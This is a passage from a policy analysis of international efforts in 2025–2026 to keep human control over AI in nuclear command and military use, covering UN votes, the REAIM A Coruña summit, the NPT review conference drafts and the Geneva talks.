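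Pakistan is right that the resolution's scope leaves a gap. A conventional drone swarm that damaged an early-warning radar could set off a nuclear crisis even with no AI in nuclear command. An autonomous delivery vehicle might also fall outside the resolution. On 3 November the American delegate complained that Russia had tested Poseidon, its underwater drone, during the committee's session. Software that steered such a weapon to its target would arguably be part of the weapon, not of the system that commands it. Unlike Pakistan, Egypt supported the resolution, but it also wanted a wider scope, with states considering AI throughout the life cycle of nuclear weapons.

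Japan, the abstaining ally whose reasons are on record, recognised the importance of the subject and praised Mexico for revising the draft, but abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia had the same reservation but voted in favour. Its delegate valued the draft for signalling that governments expected human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and openness about nuclear doctrine. Australia also urged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-weapon states, because they were the ones that had to manage the risks.

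Some supporters wanted a stronger text. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had given up "a considerable portion" of their original ambition, and that the nuclear-weapon states had withheld their support anyway. Egypt and Zimbabwe criticised the resolution's title for calling the risks "possible" when they considered them real. Zimbabwe said its vote did not condone using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and demanded "total and uncompromised human control" until states eliminated the weapons. Iran said that governments must never delegate nuclear decisions to autonomous systems.

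Mexico could not answer these objections in an explanation of vote, because the committee's rules do not allow sponsors to give one, but the sponsors had anticipated several of them in the drafting. The paragraph on opportunities, the voluntary reporting and the exception for national security all favour governments that worry about balance or secrecy. Japan and Switzerland credited Mexico's revisions, and Switzerland said they had contributed to its vote in favour. No nuclear-armed state voted for the draft despite these concessions.

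### Why governments that promise human control voted no

France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, which demanded human control, but promised to maintain that control in their joint explanation of vote. Their complaint about the text's treatment of benefits is accurate, since the only benefits it mentions concern disarmament. But this does not fully explain their opposition, because India and Japan had much the same complaint and abstained, and Australia voted in favour.

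The demand itself may have been a larger obstacle. In 2022 the three governments promised human control and involvement for "critical" actions, which each government defines for itself, while the Assembly demanded control and oversight of whole systems. A government that had automated a minor communications link could keep its promise and still seem to fall short of the Assembly's demand.

All three governments had already published the general principle, so they could claim to have met part of the Assembly's request. Showing how they "operationalise" it would create another difficulty, because they would have to say who checks a warning, how long that person has and what happens if the analyst disagrees with the machine's output. The agenda item ensured that other governments could ask about this in 2026. On 3 November the American delegate asked sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to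 propose them only every two or three years, to avoid repeating "the same contentious votes". All of this is consistent with Mennesson and Harjani's view that some nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid the expectations a resolution might create, but none of the three governments gave that as a reason.

The emphasis on disarmament probably mattered less. In the same statement, the three governments objected to several other drafts for referring to the TPNW or implying that any use of nuclear weapons would devastate all humanity. Mexico's draft does neither, and they did not object to it on those grounds.

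The United States had an additional motive, because the Trump administration rejects UN efforts to control AI. France and the United Kingdom evidently did not share it, since both voted for resolution 80/58 and the Geneva talks it created. They must have objected either to this text or to the UN taking up nuclear command, but it is unclear from their short statement which.

Bjertén and Varella call the resolution an important step, and see "grave danger" in nuclear-armed states and some of their allies opposing it or abstaining. That conclusion is too broad for France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their votes show reluctance to let the Assembly set the terms, but are poor evidence that they plan to automate nuclear decisions. Russia, Israel and North Korea are harder to assess because they voted against the resolution without making a comparable promise.

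### Three wordings, three systems

Governments had now produced three main formulas for human control over nuclear weapons:

- **The Biden–Xi statement (Lima, November 2024):** the two presidents affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use ...".
- **The Seoul Blueprint (September 2024):** the endorsing states considered human "control and involvement" especially crucial for all actions "critical to informing and executing" sovereign decisions on nuclear use.
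- **Resolution 80/23 (December 2025):** the Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear-weapon states to declare that those with AI would not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use.

None of these texts is legally binding, so a system can at most conflict with their wording. Three hypothetical systems illustrate how the texts differ. Each is designed to involve as few people as possible while leaving the launch decision to the national leader. The first is software that ranks missile warnings by how likely they are to be real and sends the most urgent ones to the leader without an analyst checking them. The second is a planning tool that drafts and ranks strike options for the leader without review by military staff. The third is an automatic relay that encodes the leader's authenticated order and transmits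 it to the forces. No officer handles the message or can stop it, though the crews must still carry it out.

| System | Biden–Xi statement | Seoul Blueprint | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks warnings | Permits | Conflicts | Unclear |
| Tool that drafts options | Permits | Probably conflicts | Unclear |
| Automatic relay of orders | Permits | Unclear | Conflicts |

The Biden–Xi statement permits all three because the leader still makes the decision. It would permit them even if the ranking were wrong, the tool left out every option short of a nuclear strike, and the leader had two minutes to choose. The presidents did not define control. One could argue that a leader who sees only what software has selected does not really control the decision, but their sentence does not require that reading.

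The Blueprint is stricter about warning and advice. A ranking of missile warnings is plainly critical to informing a decision on nuclear use, so a system that produces one without an analyst conflicts with the Blueprint's wording. The planning tool probably conflicts with it for the same reason. A government could reply that the leader's reading of the options counts as human involvement, but then the word "informing" would add almost nothing, because someone always reads the advice before deciding. The relay is harder to judge. Transmitting an order is critical to executing it, and nobody takes part in the transmission. But a person gives the order and other people carry it out, and the Blueprint does not specify whether that is enough or whether someone must also be involved at every step in between.

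The relay is the simplest case under resolution 80/23, because the demand explicitly covers communications systems and a relay that nobody can monitor or stop is not under human oversight. The other two cases depend on what the Assembly meant by "command, control and communications systems". Specialists normally include early warning in NC3, and the Assembly's concern about distorted decision-making suggests that the sponsors did too. But the phrase includes neither warning nor planning, and Pakistan's delegate described decision-support tools as a risk beyond NC3.

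Even if the resolution covers both systems, overseeing a system is different from checking each of its outputs. Engineers could monitor the warning software's error rate and switch it off when it performed badly, and a government could call that control and oversight even if no analyst had examined the alarm that reached the leader. The resolution covers more equipment than the Blueprint, but it may therefore require less human review of any particular warning.

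The phrase about initiating decisions is also ambiguous, because "initiate" could mean making a decision or only starting the process that leads to one. None of the three systems makes the decision, since the leader does, but software that alerts the leader to an attack starts the process every time. So do existing American warning systems, which raise alerts automatically. The sponsors presumably did not mean to condemn that practice, but the wording could be read as doing so.

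The phrase might make a difference if the relay transmitted a prepared launch order by itself whenever it lost contact with the capital. The Assembly's wording seems to rule this out, because the machine would start a nuclear attack without anyone deciding to do so at the time. Under the Biden–Xi statement, a government could argue that the leader had already decided when approving the plan. It could argue the same under resolution 80/23 if the leader "initiated" the decision in advance. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic strikes raises the question of whether such advance approval counts as a human decision, and none of the wordings resolves it.

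All three wordings permit the original AI systems for warning, planning and communications once people have a real part in them, with an analyst comparing each warning with a second source, staff reviewing the options, and an officer able to halt a mistaken message. None requires that the analyst have enough time or independent information to disagree with the software. A hurried officer could satisfy the Blueprint's "involvement" by approving an assessment without being able to test it.

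The wordings also differ in who supports them. ORF's article attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear-armed states and the rest. Uneven commitments are the easiest of these to see in the record. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States accepted both the Lima statement and the Blueprint. China accepted only the Lima statement, while France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom accepted only the Blueprint. The other four accepted neither.

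## The A Coruña summit, February 2026

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, with the Netherlands and South Korea as co-hosts. Government delegations from 85 countries attended, according to *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (CISS, Tsinghua University, 2026). The sessions covered the technology, its military uses and its governance in turn. The hosts wrote in *Summit 2026* (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs) that it was time for "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" to put the agreed principles into effect.

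### Who endorsed the outcome document

Thirty-five governments endorsed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, on the closing day, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) put the number at 40, and by July the official list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* had grown to 45.

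| Summit | Endorsing states | Nuclear-armed states among them |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 57 | China, France, United Kingdom, United States |
| Seoul, 2024 | 61 | France, Pakistan, United Kingdom, United States |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 (35 on the closing day) | France, Pakistan, United Kingdom |

The size of the drop in endorsements depends on when they are counted. The South Korean government announced 61 endorsements after the Seoul summit, so the comparable drop is from 61 to 35, or 43%. A year later, *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission on military AI (GC REAIM), put the Seoul total at 63. Spain's later list has 45 names, and the drop from 63 to 45 is 29%.

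Thirty-one of the 45 countries on the list are European, counting Armenia, Georgia and Türkiye. Four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). These regional totals are the same as in The Hague in 2023, before either round of regional consultations. Thirteen of the 17 African countries at the 2025 Nairobi consultation are not on the list.

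The A Coruña document was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both countries sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. Russia did not attend. The American decision fits a wider change of policy. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, promises "hard-nosed realism" instead of "utopian idealism", and limits the use of AI only by requiring that it be lawful.

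Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department led China's delegation. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he told the summit that countries should keep weapon systems under human control at all times and support the UN's role. His position on human control was stronger than that of the text China declined to endorse. Geopolitechs also summarises an unofficial explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, who wrote that China found "responsible use" too vague, feared that the rules would entrench Western dominance, and wanted room to develop its own military AI while it caught up.

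According to Just Security, China rejected the Blueprint in 2024 mainly because of its sentence on nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text has no such sentence and China still did not endorse it, so by 2026 China must have had other objections too.

### What Pathways to Action contains

The text, REAIM (2026), has 28 paragraphs. In the first seven, the endorsers set out shared views about military AI and the purpose of REAIM. In the other 21, they "invite" states, companies, researchers and others to take steps, "as applicable". Three paragraphs of the Blueprint began with "commit", but none of these 21 does. The steps are still more specific than anything in the Blueprint, whose endorsers mostly promised to keep discussing such measures.

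In the paragraphs on law and general practice, the endorsers call for compliance with international law and a "responsible by design" approach, in which developers build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the planning stage. States and individuals remain accountable for their failures to act as well as their actions. The endorsers also warn that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mention artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (systems that would match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks), neither of which appears in the Blueprint.

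Decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The appropriate level of human involvement depends on factors including the operation, the system's function, the risks and benefits, and the operators' training and fatigue. Fatigue could be a reason to relieve tired operators or to let the machine do more, and the endorsers do not say which they mean. The Call to Action was similarly ambiguous about human limitations.

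The longest part of the text recommends national measures. Operators should train with a system before using it in operations. Developers should test it for defined uses, with stricter requirements where the risks are greater, and keep records so that others can trace what happened if there is an incident. Each government should consider appointing someone such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer" to coordinate its ministries. States should "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" audit trails, but they need only "consider" risk assessments, so a government could follow that recommendation without completing one.

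Internationally, the endorsers propose voluntary confidence-building measures. Governments could share their policies and methods of legal review where national security allows, visit one another's centres of excellence, hold joint exercises and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. In the final paragraphs, the endorsers encourage states to support research on AI reliability, make their national industries aware of the REAIM principles, and invite companies to deal early with problems in how people and machines interact.

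During the Nairobi consultation, Spain had said it wanted the summit to establish that people keep responsibility for and control over critical decisions such as the use of force. The summit text affirms responsibility but does not contain the phrases "human control" or "use of force". The Blueprint had at least called for "appropriate measures" on human judgement and control over the use of force.

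### What happened to the nuclear sentence

Pathways to Action does not contain the word "nuclear". The Blueprint endorsed in Seoul had called human control and involvement "especially crucial" for all actions that inform or execute a decision on using nuclear weapons. Pathways to Action also drops the Blueprint's passage on weapons of mass destruction. It cites General Assembly resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 on military AI, but not resolution 80/23 on nuclear command, which the Assembly adopted on the same day as 80/58.

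The general recommendations could still apply to nuclear command. For example, a planning tool that ranks strike options is a decision-support system, and a crisis hotline would be useful whatever weapons were involved. The endorsers also say they are building on the Blueprint, and the new text does not withdraw the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons. But a government that endorsed only Pathways to Action has made no statement through REAIM about who should control nuclear weapons.

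RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains the lack of a binding commitment well, but it explains less well the omission of the non-binding sentence, which France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had all accepted in Seoul. France and the United Kingdom had also repeated their own promise at the UN three months before the summit.

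Another possible reason for the omission is that Latin American and Caribbean governments had repeated their objection eight weeks earlier that such a sentence could legitimise nuclear weapons. Afina reports that some governments had wanted the text to acknowledge this objection, but leaving the subject out avoided it instead. If the hosts hoped the omission would gain endorsements, they had little success, since Brazil, Mexico and Costa Rica are still not on the list.

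### The Global Commission and its report

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission at the 2023 summit and asked the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, to run its secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired its 17 commissioners, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Their 31 expert advisers included Afina, Persi Paoli and Jessica Dorsey, who had criticised the Call to Action for lacking any means of enforcement.

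From July 2024 the commission met in North America, East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe. These were meetings of commissioners and experts, separate from the REAIM consultations with governments. HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Seoul, South Korea* records a session on 11 September 2024, the day after the second summit closed, followed by a symposium. HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting The Hague, The Netherlands* describes a two-day meeting in June 2025, also with a symposium. The commission held no regional meeting in Latin America. Ministries from Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom submitted comments while the report was being drafted, but the commissioners say its conclusions are their own.

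The report has three guiding principles, which concern compliance with international law, structured development and testing, and support for the people who use AI. It then makes five core recommendations. RSIS found that the summit text included two of the five. Comparing the two texts gives a slightly different result:

| Core recommendation | Closest passages in Pathways to Action | Included? |
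|---|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Legal compliance, responsible design, accountability | Yes, in general terms |
| Agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise nuclear use stays under human control | None | No |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life | Training, testing, audit trails, chains of command | Yes, but without a guarantee |
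| Establish a permanent dialogue between states, industry and civil society | A request that "upcoming REAIM hosts" strengthen links with industry | Barely |
| Develop a central network of experts to share knowledge | Regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs, directories of contacts | Partly |

RSIS is right that only two of the five recommendations are clearly in the summit text. It goes too far in saying that the expert network is not reflected, because the text proposes much of the same work through regional centres instead of a central hub. The permanent dialogue is closer to missing, since the text implies that there will be more summits but sets no schedule and creates no secretariat. Only the nuclear recommendation is entirely absent.

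The commission's wording on nuclear weapons is inconsistent. It recommends a legally binding agreement, but explains beneath the recommendation that states could pursue the commitment through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A national declaration does not normally bind a state in the way a treaty would. Like the Lima statement, the recommendation covers only the decision to authorise nuclear use, so it would not apply to AI in warning and planning.

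Others have described it as more demanding. UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, said in October 2025 that the report emphasised the need to keep AI out of nuclear decision-making, a restriction that would cover much more than authorisation. UNODA's *Responsible by Design*, an account of a UN event on the report, says Horowitz highlighted the need for a legally binding instrument on human control of nuclear weapons.

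*GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026), by HCSS, the commission's secretariat, argues that the summit text's reference to the commission's report shows that the commission contributed directly to international policy. The reference proves little, since the endorsers only "take note" of the report, a diplomatic phrase that does not imply agreement. Their use of "responsible by design" is better evidence, because that was the commission's central idea and the phrase does not appear in the Blueprint.

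### Which requests from the consultations are in the text

Governments in the 2025 consultations had asked REAIM to move from principles to practice, and the summit text does so. Several details match their requests. They had proposed incident reporting and digital forensics, both of which are in the text, along with tabletop exercises and closer work with industry. Some had wanted discussion of artificial general intelligence. Others had complained that no office in their capital was responsible for military AI, a problem the proposed coordinators could solve. UNIDIR also advised the hosts, so it could have passed these requests directly to the drafters. But the commission made some of the same recommendations, and the public record does not show which source the drafters used.

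Many requests are missing or survive only in weaker form:

- **The human role:** Participants wanted to know which kinds of involvement are acceptable, and whether pressing a button counts. The text lists factors to consider but does not answer either question.
- **Armed groups:** African governments were especially worried about such groups acquiring AI. The Blueprint called for controls to prevent this, but Pathways to Action mentions non-state actors only as a threat to data.
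- **Buying AI:** Countries that import their systems wanted guidance on procurement and baseline expectations for suppliers. The text asks them to include testing in their procurement processes and adds little else.
- **REAIM itself:** Governments asked for a long-term strategy, a permanent contact point and a way to pass on knowledge when officials change posts. The text provides none of these.

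UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework for responsible industry behaviour at the summit, separate from the text. It is meant to help governments buy AI responsibly, and UNIDIR was still looking for companies to help develop it.

### Why fewer governments endorsed

Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint texts. Horowitz and Kahn give much the same explanation, and RSIS mentions the dispute over a possible American annexation of Greenland. The list of endorsers only partly supports this. Denmark, to which Greenland belongs, endorsed the text, as did every other EU member except Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states. Most of these five depend heavily on American protection against Russia, which might explain their caution, but Finland endorsed despite its long border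 with Russia. Transatlantic tension also does little to explain why so few African and Latin American governments endorsed.

Afina told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This fits the consultations, where governments without a national policy on military AI said they often felt unable to sign even general principles. A list of specific practices is harder for them to clear with several ministries in time for a summit. The ten later endorsements suggest that some governments needed more time, although they might also have been waiting to see who else would sign.

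The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the other does. This explains well why states avoid binding limits on military AI. It is a less convincing reason to reject this text, which prohibits nothing, and a government would give up little military advantage by accepting it.

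RSIS also thinks that states lost momentum when the summit was delayed from 2025 to 2026, and that after three outcome documents they were bound to question the value of continuing. But 85 countries attended, only 11 fewer than in Seoul. Attendance fell much less than willingness to sign, so any fatigue seems to have been mostly with the documents.

Some observers blame the move to the UN for the low number of endorsements. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI as a complement to REAIM. But other governments may not have treated the two processes as complementary, whatever the sponsors intended. Many had said in the consultations that they preferred the UN and lacked the staff to follow both. Two months before the summit, 167 states voted for resolution 80/58, almost four times as many as later endorsed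 Pathways to Action. The comparison is imperfect, since voting for three days of talks is easier than endorsing a list of practices, but the vote does show that most of the governments missing from Spain's list of endorsers were still willing to discuss military AI.

### The case for continuing

Horowitz and Kahn argue that REAIM connects diplomats, who mostly discuss restrictions at the UN, with armed forces that want to know how to use AI safely. They want middle powers to continue the series whether or not the United States and China take part, and to take over the training and other practical help that the American declaration was meant to provide. Horowitz sat on the Global Commission, so he has a stake in the series. Even so, REAIM has always depended on middle powers, and no other process was doing that practical work after the American working groups stopped. Just Security also suggests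 a year-round dialogue between governments, companies and researchers, without the UN's formal procedures.

The limits of this approach are clearest in nuclear command, where the great powers' own choices matter most. Middle powers can agree among themselves on how to test a system or train its operators, but they cannot make commitments about nuclear command for the United States, China or Russia. According to Just Security, common standards are also harder to spread without American support because much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States.

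A summit can bring people from rival countries together even when their governments sign nothing. In A Coruña, UNIDIR met researchers from Tsinghua University to discuss confidence-building measures, including lessons from the unofficial dialogue on AI that Tsinghua runs with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. RSIS recommends that a fourth summit shift from outcome documents to putting safeguards into practice. In February its analysts were unsure whether there would be one, but The Standard has since reported that Nairobi is to host it in April 2027.

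## The nuclear treaty review and the Geneva exchange, April to June 2026

The parties to the NPT held their eleventh review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, less than three months after the A Coruña summit left nuclear weapons out of its outcome document. Because the conference works by consensus, a sentence on human control in its final document would have had the agreement of all five NPT nuclear-weapon states, which no earlier text on AI in nuclear command had secured. In June, UN members held three days of informal talks on military AI in Geneva, where they could discuss the same subject but could not adopt anything.

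### How AI came before the review conference

Governments first brought AI into this review cycle as one of several new technologies. In April 2025 fourteen of them submitted the Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament's working paper, *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament* (2025), to a preparatory meeting. The fourteen included Spain, the Netherlands and South Korea, the three hosts of the A Coruña summit. They also included Kazakhstan, which sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command later that year, and Argentina, which voted against it. Switzerland, another of the fourteen, paid for UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026), a briefing held that February on what AI could mean for the treaty's three pillars: disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

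In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, Alvira (2026) described discussion of AI at NPT meetings so far as vague, and expected resistance or even a backlash if delegates turned to nuclear command. Alvira recommended starting with less sensitive technical uses, such as helping the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Governments could probably agree on such uses more easily, but an agreement on them would not address AI in warning or launch systems.

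None of the first fifteen working papers that UNODA lists for the conference has AI in its title. Requests for human control appeared in broader papers. *Messages from Moscow*, in the newsletter strategicsimplicity (2026), reports such requests from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries; the New Agenda Coalition, six states that press for disarmament; and Brazil, which also belongs to the coalition.

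Mexico is another member of the coalition. Several Latin American and Caribbean governments had objected in December 2025 that a REAIM sentence on human control could legitimise nuclear weapons. Afina did not name those governments, so Brazil and Mexico may not have been among them. Even if they were, they had a reason to treat the NPT differently because, unlike REAIM, it legally obliges its parties to pursue nuclear disarmament. Each draft paragraph on human control at the conference also included the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

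### Russia's assurance

When Russia voted against the Assembly's resolution in 2025, it did not promise human control of its own weapons. The following spring, in its national report for the conference, it said that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by its highest military and political leaders. It added that this approach does not change with technological progress and that the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons.

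As far as strategicsimplicity knew, Russia had never said this before. All five NPT nuclear-weapon states had now publicly addressed the subject, though in different terms. Russia's "field of nuclear weapons" could cover everything from early warning to launch, but the report does not specify which tasks people must perform or what makes their involvement decisive. Russia also argues in the report that more transparency does not automatically reduce strategic risks and could increase them. Other governments were therefore unlikely to learn how Russia applied the assurance.

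The newsletter hoped that Russia might now accept language on AI in the conference's final document. The successive drafts show how that hope fared.

### One paragraph in four drafts

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated the first version, known as the zero draft, on 6 May and revised it four times. The wording given here for the early versions comes from two anonymous comparisons of the *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, one showing the changes in its first revision and the other those in its second. Both are on the website of the AI chatbot Claude and carry a warning that nobody has verified them, but their main phrases match accounts by observers of the conference.

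| Draft | What people should control | Is AI named in the paragraph? | Further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | "nuclear weapons at all times" | No | Measures against risks such as entanglement and interference in command and control |
| Revision 1, 13 May | "decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | Yes | The same measures |
| Revision 2, 17 May | "decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | Yes | Measures to reduce risks and increase benefits for disarmament and non-proliferation |
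| Revision 3, 21 May | Nothing specified | No | Discussion of the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies |

The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many states supported the zero draft's call for human control. But several thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command, and several wanted it to require nuclear-weapon states to keep effective human control over decisions on nuclear use.

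Viet met both requests in the first revision by naming artificial intelligence and requiring human control over decisions to use the weapons. But this replaced the zero draft's requirement of human control over the weapons themselves. The change would matter for a weapon such as Poseidon, Russia's underwater drone. If the president ordered an attack and software then steered the drone to its target, the first revision's requirement would be met because a person had controlled the decision to use it. The zero draft arguably also required human control while the drone was on its way, because it included the words "at all times".

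The new sentence combined two older formulas. "Control and involvement" came from the 2022 statement by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the restriction to decisions resembled the Lima statement by Biden and Xi. Viet left out the most demanding part of the 2022 wording, the reference to all actions that inform or execute a decision. His sentence, like the Lima statement, would therefore not have covered software for warning and planning. In the same revision, the conference would have welcomed the nuclear-weapon states' own statements on human control, which by then included Russia's.

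The second revision required human control to be "full and effective" rather than only "effective", but it dropped the paragraph's two examples of what could go wrong, entanglement and interference in command and control. Viet added a reference to the benefits of new technology for disarmament and non-proliferation, close to the approach Alvira had recommended. The five nuclear-weapon states might have found this version easier to accept than the General Assembly's resolution, which covered entire command systems.

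The paragraph on human control stayed in the draft four days longer than a more ambitious one, which called for nuclear-weapon states to declare that they would not use nuclear weapons first. Viet struck out that call in the second revision, as a comment in Elbahtimy (2026), *The Clock Ticks Down*, noted at the time.

### Why the paragraph disappeared

On the afternoon of 18 May, delegations went through the second revision one paragraph at a time. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), shows that progress was slow. Delegations had reached the twelfth paragraph of the preamble. Two paragraphs later, Australia and Japan proposed additions to a passage on peaceful nuclear energy, and Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, pointed out that the passage was taken word for word from the treaty. Mexico and Cameroon wanted to restore the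 word "diplomatic" where Viet had written "peaceful". The paragraph on AI was the fifty-ninth of 93 in the main part of the text.

The plenary later moved behind closed doors. Early on 21 May, Viet circulated a third revision that cut those 93 paragraphs to 45. He asked delegations to decide whether they could accept the text and not to try to improve it, according to NPT News in Review's *A Distinct Lack of Urgency as the World Burns* (2026). Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) reported that day that the text no longer contained any explicit language on human control. A list of possible risk-reduction topics now included emerging technologies.

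Other parts of the text had also become weaker. The second revision had urged nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, and suggested keeping forces at the lowest feasible level of alert. In the third, the conference asked them only to "explore voluntary measures". The AI paragraph could therefore have been removed in a general effort to shorten and soften the document, even if no government had made this a condition.

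InDepthNews (2026) reports more specifically that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts, and that the final text omitted it entirely. No other published account confirms that Russia was alone, and the claim is hard to check because the sessions were closed. It is plausible, however, because Russia had argued against the General Assembly's draft in October on grounds that would also apply to this language, and China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already accepted wording at least as demanding as that in the second revision.

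If the report is right, Russia declared a commitment to human involvement in a document it wrote alone, then opposed a similar commitment in a negotiated one. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did something comparable in 2025, when they repeated their promise of human control while voting against the Assembly's resolution. A government can choose the words of a national statement and change them later, and other governments have no agreed text against which to judge its conduct.

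### Did AI contribute to the failure?

Viet announced on the evening of 22 May that the conference had no consensus on a final document, the third such failure in a row. He told reporters that no state had blocked the document, because he saw there was no agreement and never put it forward for adoption. The draft included a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, which Viet called "a very important reason" for the failure (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused to accept it, and also objected that the text no longer mentioned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

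*Let Us Not Await the Ashes* (NPT News in Review, 2026) reports that the last draft had brackets around the Iran paragraph, the usual sign of disputed wording. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) notes how quickly the failure was blamed on this paragraph alone. Viet said there were difficulties with other sections too. None of these accounts names AI as a cause. It could hardly have been one on the last day, because Viet had dropped the paragraph on human control the day before in an unsuccessful attempt to reach consensus.

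Even if states had agreed on the final draft, they would therefore not have made a joint commitment on AI and nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, a press account of the closing meeting, still lists AI among the growing threats to the world at the end of the conference.

The conference did lose a procedure that might have been useful. The third revision would have required each nuclear-weapon state to discuss its national report in person at future review conferences, in a session devoted to that state. UNODA would have collected questions from other parties in advance. The final draft kept a version of these discussions, which would have let governments ask Russia what it meant by "decisive", or ask the United States which actions it considered critical, but not until the next review conference in 2031.

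### The informal exchange in Geneva

UNODA convened the Geneva talks on 15–17 June 2026 under General Assembly resolution 80/58. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first of their kind under UN auspices. The organisers encouraged the participating governments and non-governmental organisations to consider the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI and possible next steps for the General Assembly. Government and academic experts described how armed forces were using AI.

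The United States and Russia had both voted against the resolution that created the meeting. The United States did not attend, but Russia did and argued for its position.

The American absence mattered because the experts discussed automatic targeting systems and decision-support systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Klare's example of automatic targeting is the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026. In November the American delegate had called the United States "the gold standard" for the use of AI, but no American officials were in Geneva to support that claim or to explain how staff checked Maven's suggestions and how often they rejected them.

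Many participants worried about speed, because AI can shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. This leaves people less time to judge whether the target is lawful or the data are right. The participants feared more civilian deaths, unintended escalation, errors, malfunctions and breaches of humanitarian law. These concerns apply even when an officer approves every strike, because a system that helps to identify targets can overwhelm the officer with plausible suggestions.

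Conventional war took up most of the discussion. Some participants warned that AI in nuclear command could lead to escalation, and many insisted that humans, not machines, must make decisions involving the use of nuclear weapons. This is close to the Lima wording and has the same gap. The participants' criticism of conventional systems was more demanding because they objected to how software affects human judgement before anyone decides. The same objection would apply when a president has a few minutes to respond to a machine's assessment of an attack.

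### From a ban to a voluntary pledge

In a session on possible responses, participants considered measures of very different strength. The strongest was a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems. It would go further than the treaty on autonomous weapons that many states want, because it could cover software that only proposes targets to a person. A broad ban might also cover a tool that ranks nuclear targets, but probably not early-warning software, which identifies incoming missiles rather than places to attack.

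Another proposal was a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing humans. If "exclude" meant that AI must not make the decision, an armed force could keep using a system like Maven as long as an officer approved each strike. If it meant that AI must play no part in the decision, the pledge would rule out most targeting software and nearly all AI in nuclear planning. Governments would find the first meaning much easier to accept, and a voluntary text would let each of them adopt it.

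Participants also discussed exchanging information, which the A Coruña text had recommended four months earlier. Such exchanges could show which governments have rules for decision-support systems and what those rules require, though they would not restrict any weapons. Secrecy would limit what governments disclosed about nuclear command.

Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. Russia had already defended existing law and the benefits of AI in the First Committee, and its position has some merit. Humanitarian law already prohibits attacks on civilians, whatever software a commander uses, and a ban on all AI in targeting would also prohibit tools that might help spare civilians.

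The case for binding rules is that voluntary ones depend on the governments with the most to gain from the technology, as the end of the working groups under the American declaration illustrates. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but with Russia opposed and the United States absent, a ban would probably begin without two of the main military powers.

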